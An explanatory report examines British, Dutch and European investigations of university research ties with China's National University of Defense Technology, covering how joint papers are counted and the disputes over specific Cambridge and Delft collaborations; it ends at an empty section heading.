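# European investigations of university research collaboration with China's National University of Defense Technology

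## What NUDT is and how its foreign research ties are counted

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is a military university in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province in southern China. It reports directly to the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Researchers at European universities have written papers with NUDT staff and trained its doctoral students for years. Since 2021, a British think tank and several Dutch and German newsrooms have investigated these ties. Much of their evidence consists of joint papers, which are scientific publications with at least one author at a European institution and at least one at a Chinese military institution.

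The PLA founded the school in Harbin in 1953 as its Military Academy of Engineering. According to the timeline on NUDT's *About* page, it moved to Changsha in 1970 under the name Changsha Institute of Technology, became NUDT in 1978, and absorbed five other institutions and a research institute in 2017. NUDT's English *At A Glance* page describes it as a "comprehensive research university" and never mentions the PLA. The Chinese military's own English news site names the PLA in the title of Zhang (2026), *African military officers visit Chinese PLA National University of Defense Technology*, which reported on 48 officers from 25 countries who came to discuss supercomputing, satellite navigation and artificial intelligence.

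The best source on NUDT's purpose is its guide for doctoral applicants, *2026年博士研究生招生简章* (2025). In it, NUDT describes research on military equipment as the main line of its work, with basic research feeding into weapons programmes. It claims credit for supercomputers, key equipment for satellite navigation, hypersonic propulsion and laser gyroscopes. It also repeats Xi Jinping's 2017 instruction to train a new type of military personnel and to fit its work to the demands of winning wars. NUDT also admits civilians and is offering them 764 doctoral places for 2026, but they must show the will to study for the modernisation of the country and its armed forces. An NUDT address on a paper therefore doesn't show whether the author holds a military rank.

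AI and robotics are concentrated in the College of Intelligence Science and Technology, which has 102 of those civilian places. Its supervisors offer topics familiar to any European engineering faculty, such as machine learning, pattern recognition, intelligent robots and self-driving vehicles. The same supervisor often also offers a plainly military topic, such as the control of swarms across land, sea and air alongside deep reinforcement learning, or precision guidance alongside machine learning. The college also teaches "military intelligence", meaning AI for warfare, but keeps the subject closed to civilian students. In the College of Computer Science, most supervisors in the main subject also list AI as a field. Army Recognition, relaying Chinese state media, described an NUDT team that has developed unmanned combat equipment since 2013 and won a PLA Army tender with an amphibious platform.

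NUDT belongs to China's armed forces, but it is easily confused with the Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of formally civilian universities that includes Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University. Those seven answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and spend about half of their research money on defence, according to Joske's *China Defence Universities Tracker* (2019), written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. A count of foreign research ties that includes the Seven Sons therefore covers much more than work with the Chinese military itself.

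China's policy of military-civil fusion ties the civilian universities to the army by making civilian science and industry also serve the military. Hu Jintao promoted the policy in 2007, and Xi made it a national strategy. Joske cautioned that it has not removed the barriers between the military and the rest of Chinese society, though it is weakening them in many universities.

Arguments about joint papers also use the terms "dual-use research" and "basic research". Dual-use research can serve both civilian and military purposes. For example, a method for dividing a search area among several robots can be used in earthquake rescue and in reconnaissance. Basic research is done without a particular application in mind, and export controls, including Germany's, largely exempt it. Universities defend their collaborations as basic research, but the term fits NUDT awkwardly because NUDT itself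 advertises "basic research aimed for applications".

### ASPI's 2018 study and its tracker

Later investigators started from Joske's *Picking flowers, making honey*, published in October 2018. The title comes from a saying in the PLA's newspaper about gathering flowers abroad to make honey in China. Joske searched Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed literature, for 16 PLA institutions and aliases, excluded military medicine, and counted the publications with a co-author abroad. The yearly number had risen about sevenfold in a decade. NUDT accounted for roughly 80 per cent of these publications.

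The study's best-known figure, more than 2,500 military scientists sent abroad since 2007, is a fairly loose estimate. A 2013 Chinese newspaper article reported that 1,600 NUDT scientists had gone abroad "in recent years". Joske took this to mean since 2007, or about 230 a year, and extended that rate to reach well over 2,000 by 2018. Joske then assumed that NUDT supplied 80 per cent of the travellers, as it did of the papers, and divided 2,000 by 0.8 to get 2,500. A second set of data, which Joske withheld so that nobody would take it offline, supported the result. The order of magnitude seems sound.

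The figures for single countries are even less reliable. Joske divided the 2,500 scientists according to each country's share of the joint publications. Authors in the United Kingdom appeared on about 21 per cent of these, so he attributed 525 scientists to the UK. The same method gave more than 100 for Germany. It assumes that people travel in proportion to papers, but a professor can write papers with colleagues in Changsha by email, without anyone travelling.

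Three European universities were among the ten outside China that published the most papers with the PLA between 2006 and 2017. Southampton ranked third, Manchester fifth and TU Delft seventh. Joske did not publish a separate ranking for NUDT, but it would probably look similar because NUDT accounted for four-fifths of the papers.

Joske argued against the collaboration because of what the PLA gains from it. Nearly all the scientists it sent abroad were party members who returned on time, so the host country trained them but did not keep their talent. The senders saw military value in basic research too. Before one NUDT scientist left for a doctorate in quantum physics in Sweden, a supervisor asked how weaponry could develop quickly without breakthroughs in physics. Joske accepted that a small part of the work was open and fundamental enough for the benefits to outweigh the risks, and gave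 an international neutrino experiment that includes NUDT as a possible example. Most of the scientists sent abroad also appeared to be "civilian cadres", who count as PLA members but do technical work rather than fight.

Reactions at the time were similar to those in the later European debate. A Manchester spokesman told Times Higher Education that the university complied with all legislation on applications from overseas. Steve Tsang, who directs the China Institute at SOAS in London, said that advancing science for its own sake is not part of a PLA scientist's job and that universities hosting such scientists should know what they support. Marijk van der Wende, a professor of higher education at Utrecht, wanted clearer guidance from governments, with restrictions on specific technologies and individuals but never on a whole nationality.

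ASPI followed the study in November 2019 with a public database, the China Defence Universities Tracker, which the US State Department helped to fund. It gives nearly every institution a risk label of low, medium, high or very high. The first edition rated all 52 PLA institutions very high risk, along with 20 civilian universities, the 12 leading defence companies and 8 security or intelligence institutions. Analysts base the label on how many defence laboratories and defence research topics an institution has, how closely it works with the arms industry, which agency supervises it, and whether there are known cases of espionage or other misconduct. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025) states that the result is "not a blacklist". The label describes how close a university is to the military, so a joint paper on fluid dynamics and one on missile guidance carry the same label if the same Chinese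 university is on both.

In September 2025, ASPI expanded the tracker to more than 180 institutions. It also revised the ratings and added new research on more than 60 entries, including links to defence companies and Russian research institutes. The Russian links reflect a newer worry, described in The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*, that knowledge reaching China may now also help Russia in Ukraine. ASPI has updated the tracker monthly in 2026, and the August update recorded a new president at NUDT, who came from the PLA's Rocket Force Engineering University. A European university checking a partner now needs a subscription for most of the detail, since ASPI's *Major Expansion* page offers only three full profiles for free, and NUDT's is not among them.

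### How a count of joint papers works

The American study *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) counts papers that researchers in the United States published with Chinese defence laboratories between January 2019 and July 2025, and gives the numbers at each stage of the procedure. The three worked for the Center for Research Security & Integrity (CRSI), a non-profit that campaigns for tighter rules, and one of them is an investigator for the House Select Committee on China. Their conclusions are partisan in that sense, but readers can inspect the method.

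Investigators first choose which Chinese institutions to include, and this choice affects the total more than any later step. They can search for NUDT alone, for the whole PLA, or for the PLA and the Seven Sons together. Stoff and colleagues started from more than 200 laboratories that they knew or suspected did defence work.

The next step is to list every name under which these institutions publish, including spellings with both "Defense" and "Defence". Joske found PLA scientists who gave the names of institutes that existed only on paper, although NUDT seemed to have dropped its own old cover name, Changsha Institute of Technology. English translations can also leave out the words "national defense". One NUDT laboratory has a Chinese name that means "National Defense Science and Technology Key Laboratory of Information Systems Engineering", but its English name is "Science and Technology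 on Information Systems Engineering Laboratory". The English name of a second NUDT laboratory, for ceramic fibres and composites, has the same omission. Stoff and colleagues confirmed 45 defence laboratories with American co-authors and wrote that only two of them keep the word "defense" in any English name (their own appendix has a third). They call the omission deliberate. A search for "National University of Defense Technology" therefore misses any author who gives the laboratory's name without the university's.

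The investigator then searches for all the names in a publication database. ASPI used Scopus. CRSI used Dimensions and found more than 50,000 records, which it cut to about 2,000 by keeping only those with an author address in the United States. The investigator then removes duplicates, since the same article may appear under two name variants or as both a conference paper and a journal article. CRSI also excluded papers with more than 15 authors, on the assumption that two people on so long a list may never have communicated, and dropped laboratories whose defence status it could not confirm. That left 1,793 papers, or about 3 per cent of the 45 laboratories' publications in the database.

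Investigators read the papers only in the last step, and usually only a sample of them, to judge whether the work could have a military use. This requires specialists, and two of them may well disagree about a paper on, say, drone coordination.

Totals for several countries need one more precaution. Suppose that researchers in Changsha, Delft and Bonn write one paper together, and that Changsha and Delft then write another without Bonn:

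| Invented paper | Europe | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changsha, Delft and Bonn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changsha and Delft | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If Europe has two joint papers with NUDT and one of them involves universities in two European countries, the national totals add up to three. Each national figure is correct, but adding them counts the shared paper twice. Joske named this double counting as a major shortcoming of the country estimates. The same problem affects any comparison between a sum of national counts and the 2,994 joint papers that Follow the Money and its partners later reported for Europe.

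### What the numbers leave out

Stoff and colleagues call such data "a crude measure". One project can produce many papers. The University of Tennessee in Knoxville led their list with 88 papers, but most came from a collaboration between one senior professor and one research group at a Chinese university, which seems to have begun before 2010. A high count can reflect a broad institutional partnership or the work of a few researchers, and these call for different responses from a university.

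A list of authors does not show who did what. The European partner may have supplied the central idea, a measurement, or corrections to the English, and the database records all three the same way. It also does not record whether the paper came out of a formal agreement or whether China paid for people or equipment. An article may appear years after the work, so a university that stopped a collaboration in 2023 can still have new joint papers in 2025.

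The hardest thing to establish is whether the military used the results of joint research. CRSI did not assess any paper's technical contribution or accuse any of the American institutions of breaking the law. It argued that foreign partners must assume a defence laboratory looks for military applications in everything it does. That is a reasonable assumption about NUDT's motives, since its own prospectus centres on weapons research. Showing that a particular algorithm from a joint paper went into a particular weapon would require other evidence.

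A count of joint papers can also understate research ties. Joske estimates that about half of the scientists the PLA sent abroad went for visits of up to a year, and few of those visitors left any trace online. A search for joint papers will miss any who learned something in a European laboratory but published nothing with their hosts.

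## The Civitas report on British universities

Civitas, a right-of-centre think tank in London, examined some of the ties that a search for joint papers misses, such as visiting posts and Chinese funding for British laboratories. *Inadvertently Arming China?* (Tylecote and Clark, 2021) describes British universities that had research centres sponsored by Chinese arms makers, or staff who worked with Chinese universities close to the military. Tylecote and Clark collected cases and did not attempt a full count of papers, so their report can show that a tie existed but not how common such ties were.

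Radomir Tylecote directed Civitas's defence and security unit. Robert Clark had served nine years in the British Army and held a fellowship at the Henry Jackson Society, another conservative think tank. *How UK universities and nuclear power companies got into bed*, a blog post (Lowry, 2021), quotes their reasoning at length. They argued that China wants to match the US military by 2027, and that military-civil fusion makes it very hard to know whether work for the civilian arm of a Chinese arms company will stay civilian. British research councils also paid for much of the research at these centres. They concluded that Britain risked helping to fund a rival's weapons technology while spending little on its own, and called this "strategic incoherence". Their argument depends only on a risk of military use, so they did not have to trace any British result into a Chinese weapon.

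Chinascope's *Report Reveals Beijing’s Sponsorship of High-Technology Research in Leading UK Universities* lists sponsored research on metals, ceramics, shipbuilding, hypersonic flight, drones, AI, facial recognition, and robots for land, sea and space.

### What the revision changed

Civitas first published the report online only, on 8 February 2021, to leave room for corrections, and issued a revised edition on 24 February. The Mail on Sunday had previewed the report on 7 February in Birrell and Owen's *MI6 fears over UK university links to Beijing*, which gave different figures, presumably from a draft. Research Professional News' *Think tank report highlights concerns over UK university research links* quoted the first edition's figure for the Russell Group, an association of 24 research-intensive universities.

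| | Preview, 7 February | First edition, 8 February | Revised edition, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| British universities examined | 20 | at least 15 | up to 15 |
| Chinese military-linked universities | 29 | 22 | 22 |
| Russell Group universities with ties | 14 of 24 | 15 of 24 | over half of 24 |
| Wording on those ties | "having ties" | "have" relationships | "have or have had" relationships |

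Each change between the two editions made the claim more cautious. "At least 15", a minimum, became "up to 15", a maximum, and "have or have had" includes relationships that had already ended. Anyone who cites "15 of the 24" as a count of current partnerships is relying on wording that Civitas withdrew within about two weeks. The number of Chinese universities fell from 29 to 22, possibly because the second edition left out those with lower risk ratings. According to Birrell and Owen, ASPI rated 12 of the 29 very high risk and another ten high risk.

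In the report's long disclaimer, Tylecote and Clark say they are not accusing any researcher or university of knowingly helping the Chinese military, or any researcher of breaking the law or university rules. They assume that British scientists never intended their work for military use, and accept that some of it may only ever have civilian uses. They included some cases only because the research might improve the business or academic standing of a military-linked institution. A university's appearance in the report is therefore weak evidence that its research had military value.

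### NUDT and Cambridge

Birrell and Owen reported that eight British universities had ties to NUDT, one of them through a formal partnership. Cambridge is the only one they named. The fullest account of Cambridge's ties and its responses is *Cambridge University deny accusations of inadvertently furthering Chinese military capabilities*, in the student newspaper Varsity. The three ties it describes concern gyroscopes, aerogels and granular materials. None was an AI project, although gyroscopes are related to robotics, since a drone or missile that steers itself has to measure its orientation.

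On gyroscopes, Tylecote and Clark wrote that researchers at the Cavendish Laboratory, Cambridge's physics department, had cooperated with NUDT, which Japan had sanctioned over missile development and whose gyroscope laboratory is a listed military facility. They also quoted a 2018 Chinese government statement that exchanges with Cambridge would "greatly raise the nation's power" in defence, communications and precise navigation. Cambridge replied that the Cavendish had never had any project, grant or contract with NUDT. The two groups had signed a memorandum of understanding, but it produced no formal research funding and lapsed in 2018.

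Both sides agree that a memorandum existed. A spokesperson's statement that Cambridge "has no formal links" with NUDT was compatible with this, because it was in the present tense. The Chinese statement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is an official's forecast of benefits, made in the year the memorandum lapsed, and officials often oversell international agreements. It does show that the Chinese side valued the exchange for its usefulness to defence, which a British physicist signing a memorandum might not have known.

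The second tie was a 2019 visit to the Cambridge Graphene Centre by an expert on nanoporous aerogels, which are very light, porous solids that insulate against heat. The Civitas report suggested that they could be used in coatings for hypersonic missiles. Cambridge replied that the visitor "had expertise that Cambridge wanted, not the other way around", did no experiments, had no access to laboratories and did not attend group meetings. Two students began working on aerogels after the visit, without NUDT's involvement. If Cambridge's account is right, knowledge flowed mostly towards Britain. Against that, the report offered only a general military use for the material.

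The third tie was closer, as a Bye-Fellow of Gonville and Caius College was also a visiting professor at NUDT. The Bye-Fellow taught physics at the college for up to six hours a week and was a long-term visitor at the Cavendish. The Bye-Fellow told Varsity that the NUDT post had meant spending three months a year in Changsha from June 2014 to June 2017, teaching a course and jointly supervising three postgraduates. Its main aim was to "increase the prestige of NUDT in fundamental science". All the research was on granular materials such as sand and appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and the Bye-Fellow believed it had no possible military application.

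Tylecote and Clark emphasised that the Bye-Fellow had published with an NUDT colleague who had also written a paper on simulating the effects of X-rays from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. The Bye-Fellow had no part in that paper, so this is guilt by association, and Cambridge had some reason to complain of "tenuous links". They also conceded that nothing suggested an illicit transfer of knowledge. The Bye-Fellow's own account is better evidence, because it confirms that a physicist with a Cambridge affiliation worked for a PLA university and helped to train its students. Cambridge answered that the Bye-Fellow was not its employee and that colleges are separate legal bodies. This settles who was responsible for the appointment, but the Bye-Fellow still taught in Changsha.

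Cambridge's spokesperson called the report as a whole "a disingenuous misrepresentation", which Varsity's summary line changed to "disingenuous misinformation". "Misrepresentation" describes the dispute better, since Cambridge confirmed most of the underlying facts and objected to how the report presented them.

An older case at Manchester was more closely related to AI. Joske had described a doctoral student who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and then returned to a research post at NUDT, which had sent the student abroad. According to Times Higher Education's *Western universities urged to rethink Chinese military ties*, Joske cited a Chinese newspaper report that the researcher aimed to use graphene in military AI and electromagnetic shielding. This case is stronger than the one about aerogels because a Chinese source linked a specific line of research to a military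 purpose. But that was a goal for later work, and the thesis itself may have been ordinary materials science.

### Defence companies and the universities' replies

Most of the publicity around the report concerned Chinese arms companies and civilian universities, not NUDT. In an article for The Sunday Guardian, *UK universities’ research with Chinese military a growing concern for India*, Tylecote and Clark singled out a centre at Manchester for the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), which develops intercontinental missiles. One of the centre's papers addressed how to get several vehicles to the same point at the same moment, and used missiles as an illustration. Each vehicle has to adjust its speed or path to the expected arrival of the others, which is also a standard task in drone coordination. This is among Tylecote and Clark's better examples because the paper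 itself showed the military use. Manchester said the centre had closed, though Tylecote and Clark noted that its staff were still at the university.

A Cranfield researcher in electronic warfare had Chinese funding for cameras that automatically spot people with physical signs of stress. The researcher was also a visiting professor at a Chinese university that does military research in optoelectronics. Surrey worked on 5G with a CASC subsidiary. Ties to the Seven Sons of National Defence were more common. Birrell and Owen reported that eight British universities had ties with Beihang University and three with Harbin Institute of Technology. Southampton taught jointly with Harbin Engineering University, and Queen Mary in London with Northwestern Polytechnical University. Both Chinese universities are also among the seven.

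The universities mostly replied that they followed the rules. Manchester and Strathclyde told the Mail on Sunday that they worked with the authorities to comply with export procedures, and Queen Mary pointed to its "rigorous procedures" on security and ethics. Southampton gave a more specific defence, saying that the Harbin partnership simply replicated its undergraduate courses, which makes a transfer of advanced research less likely. Imperial College London told Civitas that it did no classified research. These replies do not fully answer the report's argument that the rules themselves were inadequate and that open research can also have military uses.

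Imperial College London later changed course and confirmed in September 2022 that it would close two centres with Chinese aerospace and defence sponsors, according to Times Higher Education's *Imperial College London to close China-sponsored research centres* (2022). The aircraft maker AVIC sponsored one of them, and spending on that centre came to between £5 million and £6 million from 2012 to 2022, according to the college's records. At a UK Parliament committee hearing in February 2023, the witness Fiona Quimbre called such links "the tip of the iceberg" because they can at least be traced, unlike talent programmes or new forms of donation.

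Cambridge also decided to end a partnership. The Times reported that the university had worked on four projects with the Beijing Institute of Aerospace Control Devices, a CASC subsidiary. In 2021 Cambridge had denied formal links with "any other Chinese military organisation" besides NUDT. The denial could be literally true because CASC is a state-owned company, but it gave readers little idea of how much the university worked with the arms industry.

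### What the government did

Tylecote and Clark wanted the government to publish a list of Chinese companies and institutions barred from sponsoring or joining British research. They also proposed a body to monitor university sponsorship, much as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases for security risks.

Some measures were already under way when the report came out. Ministers had introduced the National Security and Investment Bill in November 2020, and the resulting Act lets them examine foreign purchases of companies and assets. They had also extended the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which requires certain foreign nationals to get clearance before studying sensitive subjects, to cover advanced conventional weapons technology. Manchester had just cancelled an agreement with China Electronics Technology Corporation after the Commons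 foreign affairs committee wrote to the university about the company's role in the surveillance of Uyghurs.

An inquiry into academics' compliance with export controls also predated the Civitas report. Birrell and Owen reported that more than a dozen universities were under investigation and might receive enforcement notices from the tax and customs authority. They traced the inquiry to an October 2020 report by the Henry Jackson Society, where Clark worked, that had criticised the government for prosecuting no academics. The Times reported that almost 200 academics were under investigation, in a passage quoted in *BOMBSHELL*, an article on the partisan website The National Pulse. No prosecution or enforcement notice from this inquiry seems to have become public, so the figure of 200 does not show how many academics broke the law.

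Other steps followed the report, although it may not have caused them. In May 2021 the government extended ATAS from students to researchers and announced a Research Collaboration Advice Team to help universities judge the risks of foreign partnerships. In July, Tylecote and White argued in *Towards Strategic Coherence* (2021) that these measures were not enough. They wanted ATAS to exclude staff and students of certain military-linked universities, whatever their subject. They also objected to placing the new Investment Security Unit in the business ministry, which they expected to favour inward investment.

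The report's complaint about export law is directly relevant to joint papers. Published research falls outside the controls because it is in the public domain, but a collaboration also produces unpublished results and practical know-how. The report wanted the government to state clearly that restrictions may still apply to those. It also said that departments should set out every use their research could have, not just the one they have in mind. That would be very hard in basic research, because nobody can list the uses of a result in advance.

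The government never adopted the central proposal, a public list. When asked in December 2025 about universities' relationships with Chinese military institutions, the education minister Josh MacAlister said that universities were independent and responsible for assessing their own arrangements, with support from the advice team (Parallel Parliament, *Universities*, 2025).

### Later counts and current policy

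Clark returned to the subject in October 2022 with *Inadvertently Arming China? One Year On* (Clark, 2022), which counted at least 60 Chinese nationals who had worked at British universities and research institutes in the previous 18 months and had come from arms companies or from universities that ASPI rated high or very high risk. Some had only recently left those institutions, and others were still on their lists. Clark added in *Why are our universities still cosy with China?* that the 60 included at least two active PLA members on two British campuses. Clark could thus identify very few soldiers, and the ties of the other 58 or so varied widely in strength. The report's subtitle also changed from the Chinese military's "potential exploitation" of British research to its "exploitation", though the disclaimer still referred only to a risk.

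In 2023 Civitas calculated from freedom-of-information replies that 46 British institutions had received between £122 million and £156 million from Chinese sources since 2017, according to The PIE News. Up to a third of the money came from sources linked to the Chinese military or under American bans, according to a question in the House of Lords. Viscount Camrose, then a science minister, replied in an answer published by Parallel Parliament that the government would not accept collaborations that compromise national security.

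The largest recent figure comes from Strider, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells intelligence on such risks. Its report *Chinese Government Exploiting UK Universities to Advance Military Technology* (2025) gives a total of more than 8,000 joint publications and collaborations between British researchers and Chinese military-linked institutions since 2020. The total covers the Seven Sons, as The Sunday Times noted. Nearly 400 of the papers, or about one in twenty, had NUDT co-authors. Follow the Money and its partners had earlier counted 1,389 British joint papers with Chinese military institutions. Strider's NUDT figure is plausible by comparison, and it suggests that British researchers kept publishing with NUDT after 2020, although some of the papers will report older work.

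*United Kingdom* (2025), from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), recorded 1,108 ties between British and Chinese universities. About 100 of these, or 9.4 per cent, involved a Chinese university with a high or very high ASPI risk rating.

The clearest recent AI case involves Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, a joint venture in China with the University of Liverpool. According to ASPI, it received NUDT funding in 2024 for a deep-learning project. The project dealt with software that recognises how a radio signal carries its data, and with ways to protect that software from signals altered to fool it. Such software can help manage crowded civilian frequencies, but armies can also use it to identify enemy transmissions. NUDT's funding makes this tie more direct than co-authorship. Senior Liverpool staff sit on the joint university's board, though that does not mean they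 knew of the grant.

British policy in 2026 combines encouragement with warnings. In November 2025 the government named four fields for scientific cooperation with China: climate and environment, planetary science and astronomy, health, and agriculture. The list names welcome subjects rather than unwelcome partners, which is nearly the reverse of what Civitas proposed. It omits AI and robotics but does not forbid them. In February 2026 the security service MI5 reportedly called in more than 70 vice-chancellors, mainly to warn them about foreign intimidation and censorship, according to *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI.

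Universities have academic and financial reasons to keep working with China. In evidence to the UK Parliament, the sector pointed out that Chinese researchers wrote 68 per cent of the most-cited battery papers from 2019 to 2023, so Britain would also lose knowledge by cutting ties. Fees from Chinese students made up about 10 per cent of Russell Group revenue in 2023–24, according to the RUSI commentary. The commentary also recommends that governments name restricted fields, share intelligence with universities, and compensate those that lose Chinese income. In return, universities would have to diversify their outside funding and vet Chinese students and researchers, including for possible involvement in military research.

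## Delta and Follow the Money: Dutch universities and the count across Europe

Dutch journalists were investigating Chinese military scientists at TU Delft well before Civitas wrote about Britain. In June 2019 the television programme Nieuwsuur used public sources to list more than 20 Chinese scientists who had graduated from a military university and then taken a doctorate at Delft. According to NL Times' *Engineers trained by Chinese military not monitored while at Dutch universities*, many had worked on civilian subjects that could later serve military purposes. Nieuwsuur's examples were algorithms for analysing and influencing social media users and models for war simulations, although the latter does not seem to be a civilian subject.

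The Dutch government had just warned in its China strategy that knowledge could leak through universities, but it left the universities to check their doctoral candidates' backgrounds. Rob Mudde, Delft's vice-rector, told Nieuwsuur that universities select people for their scientific quality and do not study their politics in depth. He said that if the government wanted limits, it should state them clearly and take back the responsibility. Ministers seem to have known little about the cases. When MPs asked earlier that year which dual-use technologies were at stake in Delft, the answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2019), the lower house of parliament, referred only to science, technology, engineering and mathematics in general.

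### Delta's investigation

In March 2021, Annebelle de Bruijn and Tomas van Dijk reported in Delta, TU Delft's journalistic platform, that at least 29 NUDT scientists had been doctoral candidates or guest researchers at Delft. Most had taken a master's degree at NUDT, come to Delft for a doctorate and then returned. The two journalists also examined 115 publications, on subjects that included radar, quantum computing, unmanned aircraft, satellite navigation and finding objects under water. They gave examples of research that could have a military use but did not say how many of the 115 publications fit that description.

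Delta took some care to be fair. Its editor-in-chief, Saskia Bonger, explained in Ad Valvas' *Chinese scientists at TU Delft use knowledge for national army* that Delta published all four articles in the series at once so that readers would also see how differently people viewed China 15 years earlier. The editors also stressed that most Chinese students come to Delft without ulterior motives.

Money helps explain why Delft groups accepted these candidates. Many came with a grant from the China Scholarship Council (CSC), the Chinese government body that pays for many doctoral students abroad. The grant covers about three-quarters of the costs, according to Delta's *Weighing up openness and healthy suspicion*, while a Dutch grant application can take months and may fail. The candidates were also good. Alexander Verbraeck, a professor of multi-actor systems, rated NUDT students above average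 and said Delft often learned more from them than they did from Delft.

In 2017, one doctoral candidate told a Chinese newspaper that the country and the army had chosen them to study abroad, and that their mission was to strengthen the army through science and technology. The candidate's supervisor, the computer scientist Mathijs de Weerdt, could not imagine that the candidate meant it and suspected they were saying what others expected. That may well be right. A patriotic quotation in a Chinese newspaper is poor evidence of anyone's private intentions, though it is better evidence of what the army hoped to gain by sending students.

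De Weerdt had tried to keep the research away from military use by agreeing on an abstract planning problem, with possible applications in traffic, factories and satellite navigation. He also insisted on publishing the results, code and data. But an abstract method is useful to armies as well as factories because it isn't tied to one application. Publication ensures that China gets no exclusive benefit from the results, but, as Verbraeck put it, a doctoral student goes home "with more detailed information than what is in the dissertation".

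### The through-wall radar paper

The most instructive dispute concerned a joint paper on radar that detects people through walls. Radio waves pass partly through brick and plaster, so a radar can detect the faint echo from a person on the other side and calculate the distance from the delay. Walls also slow and distort the signal, and much of the difficulty is in calculating corrections for this. A Delft professor, Yarovoy, wrote the paper with a guest researcher from NUDT who was in Delft in 2014 and 2015. Yarovoy's group also took in three NUDT doctoral candidates between 2014 and 2019.

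Yarovoy told Delta that the research had only civilian applications, such as finding people under rubble after an earthquake or monitoring someone's health at home. The group was developing a system that measures a person's walking speed and step length indoors and raises an alarm if either changes. A faculty spokesperson added that military radar needs completely different technology, and that Delft's signals came in very slowly and reached no further than one and a half metres.

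The defence experts who read the paper for Delta disagreed. Danny Pronk, who had worked for both Dutch intelligence services before joining the Clingendael Institute, an international affairs think tank, accepted that the equipment might differ in part. But he said that the underlying theory, technology and calculation models largely overlap, and that the military could develop them further.

Pronk's argument is stronger. The faculty's defence rests on how one device performs, but a paper mainly describes a method, which someone else can use to build a faster device. Yarovoy's example also weakens the distinction, since finding a person under rubble and finding one behind a wall are closely related problems. None of this shows that NUDT used the Delft work in a military radar, and Yarovoy may have had purely civilian aims throughout.

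The guest researcher's affiliations made the military interest more plausible. Besides NUDT and Delft, the paper listed a Chinese research centre whose partners include the PLA. One of the centre's founders was China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the military electronics company whose agreement with Manchester fell through over the surveillance of Uyghurs.

### Weapon systems and drones

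Two other papers looked worse at first sight. One, from 2015, was about combining weapon systems for complex combat missions, and one author was then a doctoral candidate in Delft's optimisation group. Pronk connected it to network-centric warfare, an American doctrine from the 1990s in which linked weapons strengthen one another. The candidate's supervisors, Karen Aardal and Dion Gijswijt, replied that the paper was unrelated to their research with the candidate and that they would have liked to know about it. They also said they could hardly imagine a military use for its results, which is hard to accept given that the paper is about weapons.

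A group at NUDT wrote the other paper, on flying drones safely in busy airspace, with an NUDT graduate who had since joined Verbraeck's group. Verbraeck said that the work predated the graduate's move to Delft, and that he allowed no drone research in his group because he had "no illusions" about knowledge going back to NUDT. If the supervisors are right, Delft contributed nothing to either paper beyond an author's address, though a count of joint papers could still include both.

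### The first answer from The Hague

In May 2021, the education minister, Ingrid van Engelshoven, answered questions about Delta's findings. TU Delft had told the ministry that 10 of its roughly 3,000 doctoral candidates held a master's degree from NUDT, according to the Tweede Kamer (2021). That figure is compatible with Delta's count of 29, because the university counted only its doctoral candidates as of March 2021, while Delta included guest researchers and people who had already left.

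Van Engelshoven accepted that academic work with China might sometimes have led to unwanted technology transfers, but had no specific evidence about Delft. The minister could not say how many Chinese researchers worked in the Netherlands, because there was no national register. The intelligence services did not routinely vet them, because they had no legal basis for it and singling out one nationality would be discriminatory.

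MPs also asked for a blacklist of Chinese universities. Van Engelshoven instead promised an assessment framework for risky fields that would apply to every country. This avoids discrimination, but it leaves the government without a simple rule for a case like NUDT, where a researcher's employer is a much clearer warning sign than their nationality or even their field.

### The count across Europe

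After Delta had examined one university, the Dutch investigative platform Follow the Money started the China Science Investigation to cover much of Western Europe, with support from the German non-profit newsroom CORRECTIV. Thirty journalists at 11 newsrooms in seven countries took part, including De Bruijn. They published their first results on 19 May 2022.

The partners began with about 353,000 studies by European and Chinese researchers. They selected those in which a Chinese author had a direct link to an institute of the Chinese army, according to a Follow the Money article excerpted by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank. This left 2,994 papers, or 0.85 per cent. NUDT accounted for 2,210 of them, or 74 per cent, according to NL Times' *European universities partnered with Chinese military on 3,000 studies in two decades*. That is close to the roughly 80 per cent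 Joske had found worldwide.

| Country | Joint papers with Chinese military institutions | Share of the 2,994 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1,389 | 46% |
| Germany | 349 | 12% |
| Netherlands | 288 | 10% |
| Denmark | 91 | 3% |
| Switzerland | 87 | 3% |

Some papers may appear in more than one row. The Danish figure comes from the Gatestone Institute, an American advocacy group, which also wrote that NUDT was involved in nearly half of the 2,994 papers. Gatestone seems to have misread *Are European academics helping China's military?* (2022) by DW, the German broadcaster and one of the partners, which gave "nearly half" as the British share. DW also ranked the Netherlands ahead of Germany, for which it reported at least 230 papers. DW probably counted only papers with NUDT, which would explain why its German figure is lower than the 349 in the table.

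The partners also disagree about the period. DW dates the German papers from 2000 to early 2022, and NL Times also starts the European count at the turn of the century, but Delta wrote that all 2,994 papers appeared in the previous ten years. The total averages about 135 papers a year over 22 years, or about 300 a year over ten. The longer period is more likely to be right. Neither average shows the rising trend, as Follow the Money reported that cooperation sped up from 2013, after Xi Jinping came to power.

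The papers covered subjects such as drones, AI, radar, space travel and underwater communication. Some had co-authors at the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which works on nuclear, conventional and laser weapons. Follow the Money concluded that European academics were sharing "militarily sensitive knowledge" with the Chinese army on a large scale. The count alone cannot support such a strong claim, because the partners selected papers by the authors' employers, not their content. DW was more careful and noted that several papers might come from the same project.

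Joske told DW that behind every couple of papers there was possibly a Chinese officer who had worked or studied at a European university. According to the Gatestone Institute's account of the investigation, more than 90 Chinese military scientists had gathered knowledge at Dutch institutions. That is about one for every three of the 288 papers, which roughly fits Joske's estimate.

### The Dutch universities in the count

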